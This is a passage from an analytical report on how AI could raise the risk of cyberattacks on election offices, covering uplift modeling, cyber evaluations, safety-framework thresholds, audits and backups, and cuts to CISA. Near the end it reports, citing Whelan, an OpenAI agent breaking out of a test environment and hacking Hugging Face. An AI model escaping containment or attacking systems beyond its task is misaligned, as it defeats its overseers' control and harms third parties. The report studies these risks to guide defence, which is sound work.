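They first make the estimate for attackers who get negligible help from AI, based mostly on historical data, and then for attackers with AI. To link the second estimate to AI tests, they use two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Experts consider how a model that can solve a given task would affect each of the four factors.

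One of the resulting measures is volume uplift, the change in the number of attacks:

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker, without AI)

Another is efficacy uplift, which is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. Both are ratios, so a value of 1 means no change. The uplift trials described earlier instead subtract one success rate from the other.

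Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 groups each make five attempts a year without AI, and 30 groups each make ten with it. Attempts rise from 100 to 300 a year, a volume uplift of 3. If each attempt's chance of success also rises from 2% to 3%, efficacy uplift is 1.5. Expected damage is then 4.5 times as high, provided each success does as much damage as before.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. The biggest proportional rise was in phishing by amateurs. No single factor explained the increases across all nine. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, which is some evidence that AI does more than let the same people attack more often.

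These results are very uncertain. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted estimated AI's effect in one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. In the scenario that both estimated, the human and AI probabilities were mostly similar. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers differed much more, and the humans' estimate of the overall increase could be more than ten times the AI's. Some of the human estimates were also odd. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline.

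The two exceptions were espionage by top-tier states and ransomware against large companies, where AI reduced the expected damage in the models. Claude reasoned that the tools of the time could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the reduction came from Claude giving narrower uncertainty ranges than the baseline had. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they offer for others to criticise and improve.

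The ransomware scenarios are the closest match to an attack on a county election office. In the models, AI increased the number of attackers targeting small companies but barely changed the number targeting large ones. If the same is true of public bodies, AI-assisted ransomware is a greater threat to places like Hall County than to national electoral authorities. However, the models measure harm in dollars. Restoring a lost signature database costs roughly the same in March as in October, but losing it in October can delay absentee ballots.

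The ratios also can't be calculated for attacks that have never happened. If nobody makes a kind of attack without AI, the denominator of volume uplift is zero and the ratio is undefined. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of amateurs attacking uranium-processing equipment. Changing an election result by hacking is similar, since there is no known case from which to estimate a baseline.

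Even a valid ratio may not show how small a risk is. In the invented example at the start of this report, one attack in 100 gets past the last stage. If AI triples the number of attacks that reach that stage, successes also triple. A model that ignored the last stage would also give a ratio of 3 but would overstate the number of successes a hundredfold.

The models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI, without safeguards, and they leave out defenders' reactions. Both choices probably make the estimates too high. But the AI of late 2025 was weaker than Mythos Preview and the GPT-6 models. Murray and colleagues' estimates for a future AI that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks they used were considerably higher.

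In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say they put more weight than Google DeepMind does on each step's likelihood of success and less on its cost. That approach suits attacks on elections better, because the hardest stage of such an attack is not necessarily expensive.

### Comparing the record with the tests

| Stage | What the election record suggests | What AI evaluations cover | Main gap |
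| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Rarely a barrier | Information-gathering challenges, and phishing emails that AI researched by itself | Small |
| Entry | Attackers often got in, but many failures probably went unrecorded | The most heavily tested skill, on isolated challenges and real software | Getting into a hardened network from outside |
| Movement inside the network | Unclear, because several attackers hardly needed to move | AISI's two weaker ranges and Zero Energy | Defenders who notice and respond |
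| Action on the system | Nine of 14 attackers copied, altered or blocked something | Stealing data and taking control of systems | Whether staff would notice altered records, and how long a service would stay down |
| Effect on the election | No known success | Nothing public | The whole stage |

Evaluations cover the first four stages fairly well, at least on networks without defenders, but none tests the stage at which no attacker is known to have succeeded. They focus most on entry, which the known attackers usually managed. They have improved most at measuring movement, about which the election cases provide little evidence.

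This is reasonable, because AISI and the AI developers want to know what models can do to organisations in general, and for most organisations the harm is complete once an intruder has taken the data or gained control of the systems. But a model's progress on these tests doesn't show that it is closer to being able to change an election.

The tests also have a gap that spans more than one stage. They give the model a computer to attack, so a hacking score provides little evidence about physical barriers such as locked storage, or about how often insiders will let someone past them.

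### Paper records and thousands of offices

No published AI evaluation appears to test whether the effects of an attack would survive paper records, audits and recovery. The closest evidence comes from studies that did not involve AI, such as the mock election in which few voters reported altered printouts. The outcome of an attack at this stage depends on voters, poll workers, auditors and sometimes judges, and a simulated company network includes none of them.

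The last stage is not necessarily weak just because AI evaluations don't test it. Officials have plenty of evidence from ordinary audits, recounts and outages that their fallbacks work, though much of it concerns accidents rather than deliberate attacks.

The evaluations also omit attacks on many small offices at once. Counties run much of the American system, which has more than 10,000 election jurisdictions, according to *Election Security* (2024) from the University of Michigan's STPP programme. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that CISA has repeatedly presented this decentralisation as a protection, because no single target gives an attacker the whole system. That protection is weaker if AI lets a small group attack hundreds of offices with little extra work.

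Existing tests don't measure how well a model can repeat an attack across many different targets. AISI ran its models repeatedly against one network, which measures their reliability on that network, but elections involve many different networks. Irregular's 226 challenges are more varied, but a model attempts them one at a time. Rodriguez and colleagues say evaluations should measure the ability to repeat a task across many targets, but their published results don't include it.

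Even an average success rate would not be enough to estimate the risk of a national crisis. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting into each of 1,000 election offices. If the offices are independent, it will get into about 300. If they all use identical software with identical settings, it might have a 30% chance of getting into all 1,000 and a 70% chance of getting into none. The average is 300 either way, but a national crisis is much more likely in the second case. Actual election offices are somewhere in between, since they have different networks but buy equipment from a few companies.

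Officials can also warn each other, as they did after the Illinois break-in, so an attacker working through hundreds of offices would risk triggering a wider search early. No public test seems to include targets that share warnings, so the results don't measure how much warnings would limit a large campaign.

### How much uplift is "material"?

AI developers use evaluation results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Most large developers have published safety frameworks that set thresholds for this, often in terms of uplift. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, the company assesses whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario that could end in catastrophe. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, most capability thresholds are one part of the criteria for accepting risk.

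The required amount of uplift is described in vague terms. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that every threshold for biological weapons requires "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and that developers still have to judge what this means. The Forum's later guide to hacking risks, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), says that setting and evaluating thresholds for those risks is also challenging. The Forum also advises companies to look for bottlenecks where AI could give attackers meaningful uplift, which is close to Google DeepMind's method but does not define "meaningful".

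A framework's promise to act on "material" uplift doesn't settle which results would count, and this vagueness matters because the same result can look large or small. If AI raises a novice's success rate from 5% to 15%, the rate triples, but the novice still fails 17 times out of 20. If AI raises an expert team's rate from 80% to 90%, the gain is also ten percentage points, and the team fails half as often.

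*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) identifies two further problems. Many frameworks do not specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert, and most compare a new model with existing AI models, although comparing it with an attacker who has no AI would be more informative. If each new model makes attackers 1.2 times as successful as the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after five releases attackers are about 2.5 times as successful as they were at the start.

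*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores measure what the companies have written down, so a company may be more careful in practice than its score suggests.

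The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that one developer's framework did not clearly connect its mainly qualitative danger signs to specific tests. Companies also vary substantially in how they put their thresholds into practice, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), so passing one company's test may not mean much by another's standard.

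Some other fields do set numerical limits. Murray and colleagues point to American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. But aviation regulators have far more data than anyone has on AI-assisted attacks, so an AI company that set an equally precise limit today would have little basis for claiming to have met it. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be pragmatic while the science is this uncertain, though it makes companies harder to hold to account.

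Even a precise threshold might not cover elections, because the frameworks are mostly about catastrophes. A model that helped criminals lock the files of 50 county election offices in October could do serious harm without contributing to what a company would call a catastrophe.

### Does AI change the kind of threat?

With so little measured at the last stage, people who follow election security disagree about what AI changes. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Brennan Center, a policy institute that works on voting, argued in *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026) that AI searches for software flaws differ "only in degree — not in kind" from what officials already prepare for. Its main reasons were that officials have faced skilled foreign attackers for years and that some security experts with access to Mythos Preview thought a human researcher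 could have found the same flaws.

Much of the evidence fits this view. Jessica Brandt, a specialist in foreign interference, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI helps states speed up or scale up what they already do in cyberspace. Dragos found no new techniques in the AI-assisted attack on Monterrey's water utility. AISI's December results fit less well, because the models did original research on a network with no planted route. But skilled human attackers also do such research, and a defender would face the same kind of intrusion in both cases.

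The difference looks larger from the attacker's side. The Brennan Center writes that a model like Mythos Preview could in theory let amateurs do what only sophisticated actors such as states could do before, which would be capability uplift for those amateurs. It would also affect some targets more than others. A state that Russian operators attacked in 2016 would face more attacks of a kind it has already seen, but a small county whose best protection was skilled attackers' lack of interest could face its first skilled attack.

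Even if the change is only one of degree, a large enough change can overwhelm an election office. The Brennan Center's stronger argument is that election officials do not rely on keeping intruders out. In 2016 a quarter of votes were cast on paperless systems, and now nearly every vote has a paper record. A paper ballot protects a vote equally well whether a person or an AI model attacked the machine that counted it. This argument applies to the last stage, though, and voter lists and websites have no equally strong safeguard.

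In *AI Didn't Create the Election Infrastructure Problem. It Just Made It Urgent*, Whelan (2026), an adviser on election technology at CaraDem, puts more weight on the weaknesses that remain. She writes that most electoral authorities worldwide have little or no budget or staff for cybersecurity, and that worries about disinformation have taken most of the attention and money. The UK Electoral Commission's missing updates and weak passwords illustrate her point. They were dangerous before attackers had useful AI, and they become more dangerous as exploiting them takes less skill.

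Whelan also points out that Anthropic invited no electoral authority or election technology company to Project Glasswing, which gave about fifty organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws. She attributes this to a lack of commercial interest in elections, but Anthropic has not explained its choice. Election offices may have benefited indirectly, because the participants included Microsoft, Google and Cisco, whose products many offices use, but this would not have helped with specialised software for registering voters or counting votes.

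Her article describes a better candidate for a new kind of threat than the one the Brennan Center considered. She reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, among others. She worries that an AI system pursuing an unrelated goal could damage election infrastructure in its way. Uplift doesn't cover this danger because no person intends an attack, and the risk models omit it because they start with the number of attackers.

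Whelan writes that a cyberattack on elections is only a matter of time, and she is right in that such attacks already happen. But she goes further than the evidence when she writes of the trust that will be lost afterwards, because we can't tell from the record how likely an attack is to cause lasting distrust. She also has an interest in the matter, as she leads a project on election technology and argues that civil society groups should connect electoral authorities with technology companies.

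The Brennan Center and Whelan disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both think AI makes existing weaknesses more dangerous and that governments should spend more on security. The Brennan Center is writing about American election offices after a decade of investment, while Whelan is writing about electoral authorities worldwide, many of which never had such investment.

Brian O'Neill is more pessimistic about the United States in Just Security's *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses* (2026), published two weeks before the midterms. The headline's claim depends on how fast both the threats and the defenses are changing, and the evidence is better for some parts of it than for others.

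Federal support has shrunk. In 2025, the Trump administration stopped funding the main centre for sharing threat information among election offices, according to an opinion piece in the Miami Herald. Just before the 2026 vote, CNN reported that the channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, as quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). States have responded by building their own defence networks, according to Johnson (2026), in *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*. But in the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 75% of local officials said their state or local government had provided nothing extra to make up for the federal cuts.

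There is less evidence that foreign threats to election infrastructure are maturing. CNN described Russia, China and Iran as making familiar efforts to influence voters. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also deals mainly with deceptive messages. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, President Trump warned in a televised address in July that election infrastructure was vulnerable to foreign attack, but he gave no evidence that anyone had disrupted an election. No public report has linked AI to an attack on election infrastructure in the midterms.

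The technology available to attackers has clearly matured. AISI can estimate how fast models improve because it gives successive models the same tasks. There seems to be no comparable public measure of how quickly election offices detect intruders or recover from them, so anyone who claims that threats are outpacing defences is comparing a measured rate with an unmeasured one.

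## Defensive priorities and the evidence behind them

Election officials have to choose what to protect first without knowing how fast AI-assisted attacks will grow. Halving an attacker's chance of success at entry lowers the overall risk exactly as much as halving it at the final stage, so the arithmetic alone gives no reason to favor either. But a gain at the final stage is likely to last longer, because a better AI model can cancel out an improvement at entry but can't alter paper ballots in a locked room. Officials therefore have good reason to secure the final stage first and then make the early stages slower and more expensive for attackers.

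Officials can't defend only the last stage, though. Paper ballots don't help people whose driver's licence numbers an intruder has copied, and most of the harm election offices have suffered has been theft of personal data or temporary outages.

The ratings below are judgements based on past cases and research. No public trial seems to have compared election offices with and without these measures.

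| Measure | Failure it addresses | Known cost | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper ballots | A machine count that nobody can check | Perhaps $40 million for the last paperless state | Strong |
| Audits before certification | A wrong count that nobody notices | Staff time, which rises steeply in close races | Strong in theory, uneven in practice |
| Offline backups | Deleted or locked files | No good public figure | Good, from few cases |
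| Paper pollbooks and spare ballots | Voter lists or machines that stop working | Mostly printing | Moderate |
| Rehearsed recovery | Slow, improvised responses | Staff time | Indirect |
| Multifactor authentication | Stolen or weak passwords | Low | Good |
| Prompt patching | Known flaws left open | Low for office computers, $15 million for one update to Georgia's voting system | Strong for office computers |
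| Monitoring, logs and shared warnings | Intruders who go unnoticed or repeat an attack elsewhere | About $250,000 for security tests in Minnesota | Good |
| Vendor security | Break-ins through a supplier | No good public figure | Moderate |
| Protection against traffic floods | Blocked websites | No good public figure | Moderate |

### Paper ballots

The case for paper vote records rests more on logic than on past incidents. Nobody is known to have corrupted a vote count, but if someone did, a recount without paper records could not reveal it.

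The United States has nearly eliminated paperless voting. About a quarter of votes were paperless in 2016, according to the Brennan Center. For 2026, the Bipartisan Policy Center estimated 4% in February, while America 2.0's *Election 2026* (2026), a website that tracked risks to the midterms, put the share at about 1%. The lower figure looks more likely for November, because MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, updated in late September, names Louisiana as the only state still using machines with no paper trail, and Louisiana has about 1.4% of the country's population.

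Benjamin Hovland, then an EAC commissioner, gave Congress an estimate of about $2.71 billion for replacing every voting system in the country in 2028 (EAC report attached to Hovland, 2026). If cost follows population, Louisiana's share would be around $40 million. This figure is rough, but it shows that the most valuable part of the work would account for a small share of the national cost.

Replacing the rest is less urgent for the integrity of the count, though old machines break and lose software support. By 2028 the average machine will be about 9.3 years old, and jurisdictions have usually replaced theirs at about 9.7 years. They can't replace them quickly. The EAC adopted its current security standard in February 2021, but the first voting system to meet it wasn't certified until July 2025. States then have to approve and buy the system and train people to use it.

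### What the audit laws require

Paper records protect the vote count only if someone checks them. All 50 states now have a law on post-election audits, according to America 2.0, which cites the National Conference of State Legislatures, but some of these laws require very little.

A law can also allow an audit without requiring one, as Oklahoma's 2019 statute does, according to Verified Voting's *Audit Law Database*. The MIT Election Lab considers Nebraska the only state whose statutes do not require an audit, although officials there conduct one after every statewide election. The lab counts 36 states that require a traditional audit, in which officials check a fixed share of machines, precincts or ballots, and seven that require a risk-limiting audit. Mississippi requires only a procedural audit, which examines whether staff followed the rules.

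Traditional audits vary in size and timing. Massachusetts checks 3% of its precincts, but only after presidential elections, according to Verified Voting. Hawaii checks at least 10% and finishes before it certifies the result. Georgia, whose earlier law Halderman thought too weak, has required risk-limiting audits before certification since July 2024, according to Verified Voting.

Alabama passed its audit law in 2026. R Street Institute's *Audit Law Strengthens Alabama Elections* (2026) explains that each county must audit at least one precinct in one race. Officials may use counting machines for the audit as long as they count at least 30 ballots by hand. The audit can reveal a faulty machine, but it begins too late to affect the result it checks.

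A minimal audit like this is much better at catching a statewide attack than a local one. Suppose someone tampers with the machines in 5% of the precincts in each of Alabama's 67 counties, and every county picks one precinct at random and audits the affected race. The chance that at least one county picks a tampered precinct is 1 − 0.95⁶⁷, or about 97%. If the attacker tampers with 5% of the precincts in just one county, the chance is 5%. The real chances could be lower, because county boards choose the precinct and the race.

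A risk-limiting audit avoids this weakness by adjusting the number of ballots checked to the margin. In the most efficient kind, a ballot-level comparison, officials draw ballots at random and compare each one with the machine's record of it. Suppose the reported winner leads by a share *m* of all ballots but really lost. One misread ballot can shift the margin by at most two votes, so the machines must have misread at least *m*/2 of the ballots. The chance that *n* random ballots include none of the misread ones is at most about (1 − *m*/2)ⁿ. Officials need an *n* large enough to bring this chance down to the risk limit.

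Older machines often can't export a record of each ballot. In that case, officials can use ballot polling, in which they look only at how the sampled ballots are marked. The average sample needed in a two-candidate race is roughly 2 × ln(1 ÷ risk limit) ÷ *m*². With a risk limit of 10%, the two methods compare as follows.

| Reported margin | Ballot-level comparison, if no errors turn up | Ballot polling, on average |
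| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percentage points | 45 ballots | About 460 ballots |
| 1 percentage point | 460 ballots | About 46,000 ballots |

An attacker could most easily change the outcome of a close race, and in close races new equipment cuts the cost of a good audit by a factor of about a hundred. This is a stronger reason to replace old scanners than their age is.

The MIT Election Lab warns that people often misread a 10% risk limit as a 10% chance that the result is wrong.

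Verified Voting's *Audits* also claims that good audits can deter hacking. That is plausible but very hard to show, since attackers who decide not to try leave no evidence.

The United States has no national auditing standard, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025). In February 2026 the EAC proposed 14 voluntary standards. One is that audits should finish in time for the results to be useful, which Alabama's audits would not meet. President Trump dismissed the EAC's commissioners, including Hovland, in July, so it is unclear when the draft will become final.

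### Backups, printed lists and rehearsals

Offline backups have the clearest success of any measure on the list. Ukraine's electoral authority restored its deleted system within days in 2014 because the attackers could not reach the copy. Most American states regularly back up their voter databases, according to the Brennan Center, but a backup on the same network may fail together with the original. Officials also need to practise restoring their backups, since an untested copy may be incomplete.

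States also require fallbacks at the polling place, such as printed pollbooks and pre-printed ballots. Hall County used paper registration cards for a similar purpose in 2020, but the process was slow. Staff can start using printed lists within minutes, sooner than they could restore a database.

The evidence for rehearsing recovery is weaker and mostly comes from incidents where recovery had not been rehearsed. Ukraine's district commissions had no common plan when their network failed, so they improvised. Some states do practise. In *Preparing for the 2026 Mid-Term Elections* (McMahan, 2026), the Washington secretary of state's office lists among its preparations a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented crisis, and security assessments by the National Guard.

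It is hard to tell how many local officials have planned for a cyberattack. The Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026) reports that 71% of local officials had planned for at least one disruption, but the options included changes at the Postal Service and requests for access to voting machines, so an official could say yes without having thought about hackers. The survey also found that 80% planned to coordinate with law enforcement and only 54% with a state or local IT agency.

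### Passwords, patches and monitoring

On 24 September 2026 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a security plan for the midterms. According to the plan, as reported by Coker (2026) in *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms*, attackers have tried to breach voter registration databases in all 50 states over the past decade and have succeeded in at least 20. Public reports describe only a few of these break-ins, and "success" could mean anything from viewing one record to copying the whole list. But the figure supports the view that most attacks on elections fail at some stage other than entry.

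CISA recommends multifactor authentication for everyone who uses a voter database. It requires more than a password to log in, so it would probably have stopped the intruder in State 4, who used a stolen password. For administrators, CISA prefers methods that resist phishing, such as a physical key that works only on the genuine website. These methods deserve priority as AI makes deceptive emails easier to write. Multifactor authentication would not have helped in Illinois, where the attackers exploited a flaw in a web page and needed no password.

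Installing security patches promptly would have closed the flaws that let intruders into the UK Electoral Commission. Ordinary office computers are easy to keep patched with automatic updates. The Brennan Center passes on advice to turn these on, use a password manager, and hold regular phishing training.

Patching voting machines can take longer because changes to their software can require new testing and approval. CISA blames some of the delay on outdated certification rules and vendors who are not open enough. It wants officials to align the rules so that a security update does not affect a system's certification. This seems right, but with faster approval, a bad update sent to every county would cause wider disruption than an attacker could expect to achieve. A delayed patch is also less dangerous on voting machines than on an email server if the machines are offline and officials audit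 the paper records.

Monitoring has to become much faster, since an attack run by AI can be over within hours. An alert raised on a Friday evening is of little use if nobody reads it before Monday. Few counties can afford staff at all hours, so a shared service run by the state makes more sense than a separate one in each county.

A complete log of changes to voter registrations lets officials find and reverse altered entries after an attack. This gives voter lists something closer to the protection that paper records give votes. The logs should be kept on a separate system, because the attacker in Mexico wanted logs deleted.

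### Insiders, suppliers and floods of traffic

CISA recommends sensible, long-standing precautions against insiders. Two people from different parties handle ballots together, observers watch the count, and staff record who has had custody of the equipment. These rules work best against temporary workers. In Coffee County and Mesa County, officials responsible for the equipment gave others access to it, so someone outside the county also needs to see the access records and video.

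Attackers can also reach a well-run election office's data through its suppliers. The District of Columbia's elections board did not learn that its voter roll was on its web host's server until two weeks after the breach. A contract could require suppliers to list the data they hold and report break-ins quickly. These terms would shorten the confusion after a breach, though they would not stop an attacker.

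The best evidence that protection against traffic floods can work is that Moldova's election systems withstood a very large one in 2025. Election offices can also reduce the harm from floods by publishing lists of polling places and drop boxes in more than one place.

### Britain and Ukraine

Defensive priorities depend on what a country already has in place. Britain votes on paper and counts by hand, so it needs no audit of machine counts. Its Electoral Commission failed at routine maintenance, so Britain has the most left to gain from early-stage measures.

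Ukraine also counted votes on paper in 2014 and published the results from each polling station so that outsiders could check them. This is one of the cheapest protections for a country with little money for security, and it works against dishonest officials as well as hackers. The country also needs a rehearsed fallback to keep results on time, because paper counts and published results don't prevent delays.

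### Federal money and who replaces it

Between 2018 and 2024 the federal government provided more than $1 billion to update American election technology, according to the Brennan Center. A separate four-year programme, launched in 2021, put another $1 billion into state and local cybersecurity in general. States told the EAC that they had used election security grants to replace paperless machines and harden voter databases, so the money plausibly contributed to the biggest improvement of the decade. Even so, Hovland told Congress that federal funds have covered less than 5% of the estimated cost of American elections since 2002.

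More money has not brought every state up to standard. Kiowa County Press' *Local election officials worry about federal cuts security survey shows* reports that only 22 of the 48 states that took part in a voluntary 2023 federal review met the recommended level of security. The review covered all state systems, not just election systems.

In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), 75% of local officials said their state or local government had provided no additional resources to make up for the federal help they lost in 2025. The centre emailed invitations to 8,760 officials, and 834 answered online between 27 January and 26 February. It weighted the answers by region and jurisdiction size, and gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

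That margin covers only sampling error. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and officials who were angry about the cuts may have been more likely to reply. The survey also gives the clerk of a small town the same weight as the head of elections in a large city. The 75% is therefore good evidence that most local offices got no extra help, but it doesn't show that 75% of Americans vote in places without that help, or how many offices had used the federal services before. In the same survey, 86% said government security training would be beneficial, which suggests that many officials value such services.

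### The federal cybersecurity agency

CISA used to offer much of this help free. In 2023 and 2024 it carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments, according to the Brennan Center (2026). The Trump administration then cut about 1,000 of CISA's employees, roughly a third of its workforce, and took $10 million from two cybersecurity programmes. One of these was the information-sharing centre for election offices, which now relies on paid membership. Senator Padilla's office (2026) complained in a letter to the administration that offices that can't afford to join no longer get the centre's warnings.

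The September plan came out 40 days before the election and more than a month later than promised. It lists free services such as vulnerability scanning, and in it CISA says that DHS has "consistently supported" the agency's work for election officials. In *DHS Releases 2026 Election Infrastructure Security Plan "Securing the Next 250"* (2026), Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said CISA had returned to its core mission and would implement the plan in full. In January a spokesperson had told Votebeat that any claim that CISA was not communicating with states was false.

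Several state officials disagree. ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that multiple secretaries of state could no longer get the live exercises and simulated break-ins that CISA once provided. Maine's secretary of state called CISA's communications "sporadic and irregular". According to OPB, CISA no longer participates with California in a task force that supported county offices. But Kris Warner, West Virginia's secretary of state, said some of the agency's help had been continual, including free security reviews of the state's public websites. Warner's office had also hired a departing CISA election adviser.

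These accounts are compatible if CISA kept its cheaper, more automated services and dropped those that need experienced staff. Party loyalty may have influenced them, since Warner is a Republican and the critics named in the story are Democrats. Even so, Warner acknowledged that the agency had cut back, and "consistently" is hard to defend.

States can buy replacements for some of the lost services. Minnesota expected to pay private companies about $250,000 to test its defences. If all 50 states spent as much, the total would be $12.5 million, more than the $10 million federal saving, although the two sums cover different things. Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, said in NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled* that the state had replaced almost all the services except intelligence briefings, which private companies don't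 sell. A classified briefing for state officials in October would have been the first in more than two years, but it fell through because intelligence officials couldn't set up a secure connection, according to America 2.0.

Trust may be harder to restore than funding. Citing two unnamed former officials, Mannix (2026), in *Election Officials Fear Trump Has Compromised Cybersecurity Agency*, reports that political appointees at DHS asked CISA in 2025 to secretly acquire a voting machine, hack it and pass the findings to the White House without telling the manufacturer. Career staff said this was impossible, and the appointees eventually gave up. Some states no longer share information with CISA, partly because the White House published records they had shared about the 2020 election. Warnings like the one that followed the Illinois break-in depend on the first state affected being willing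 to report the attack.

### Using AI to find flaws first

The same AI models that help attackers can help defenders find weaknesses. Election offices have barely begun to use them this way. In the Brennan Center's survey, 16% of local officials used AI at work, most often to draft social media posts and make graphics. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a larger effort. The company reports that by 22 May 2026 it and its partners had used the model Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic said progress was now limited by checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them.

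That limit is especially tight for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. On 22 May, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 patched, according to a message on the Openwall mailing list (2026). Five months into the project, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted 202 fixed and 2,096 reported but not confirmed as fixed. The number of fixes had doubled, but the queue had grown from about 1,500 to about 2,100. More than 90% of the findings had not reached a maintainer.

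In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Schneier (2026) finds it strange that so few of the flaws have been patched and objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust it without releasing details. He also denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the unpatched flaws are more worrying, because attackers could find them with other models.

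The objection that officials cannot fix flaws as fast as AI finds them is therefore correct about software in general. The problem also goes beyond speed, because partial repairs help little and most of the benefit comes from the last few. Suppose a program has 20 usable flaws, the maker fixes 10 of them, and an attacker's AI finds three of the original 20 at random. There is about an 89% chance that at least one of the three is still open. If the maker fixes 18, the chance falls to 28%.

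Two things weaken the objection for elections. First, attackers whose methods are known have mostly used old flaws that already had a fix or a standard defence, so offices can protect against them without keeping up with every newly discovered flaw. Second, an election office doesn't need flawless software if it can recover from a break-in, and offline backups and hand counts allow recovery even when the flaw was previously unknown. The objection is strongest for voter databases and public websites, which have to stay online and have no equivalent of a paper ballot.

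The Brennan Center wants Anthropic to consider extending Glasswing's protections to any software that elections depend on. Voter databases and websites would be the best place to start. They are exposed to the internet, and their makers can usually release fixes sooner because the federal certification standard for voting systems does not cover them. Voting machines would benefit too, and only a handful of companies make them. But a flaw found in October could not be fixed in every county by November.

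Anyone who runs such a search would need firm rules for handling the results. A list of unfixed flaws in voting software is useful to an attacker and to a politician who wants to discredit an election. The usual practice is to tell the manufacturer first, which guards against both uses. The DHS appointees reportedly wanted CISA to skip that step.
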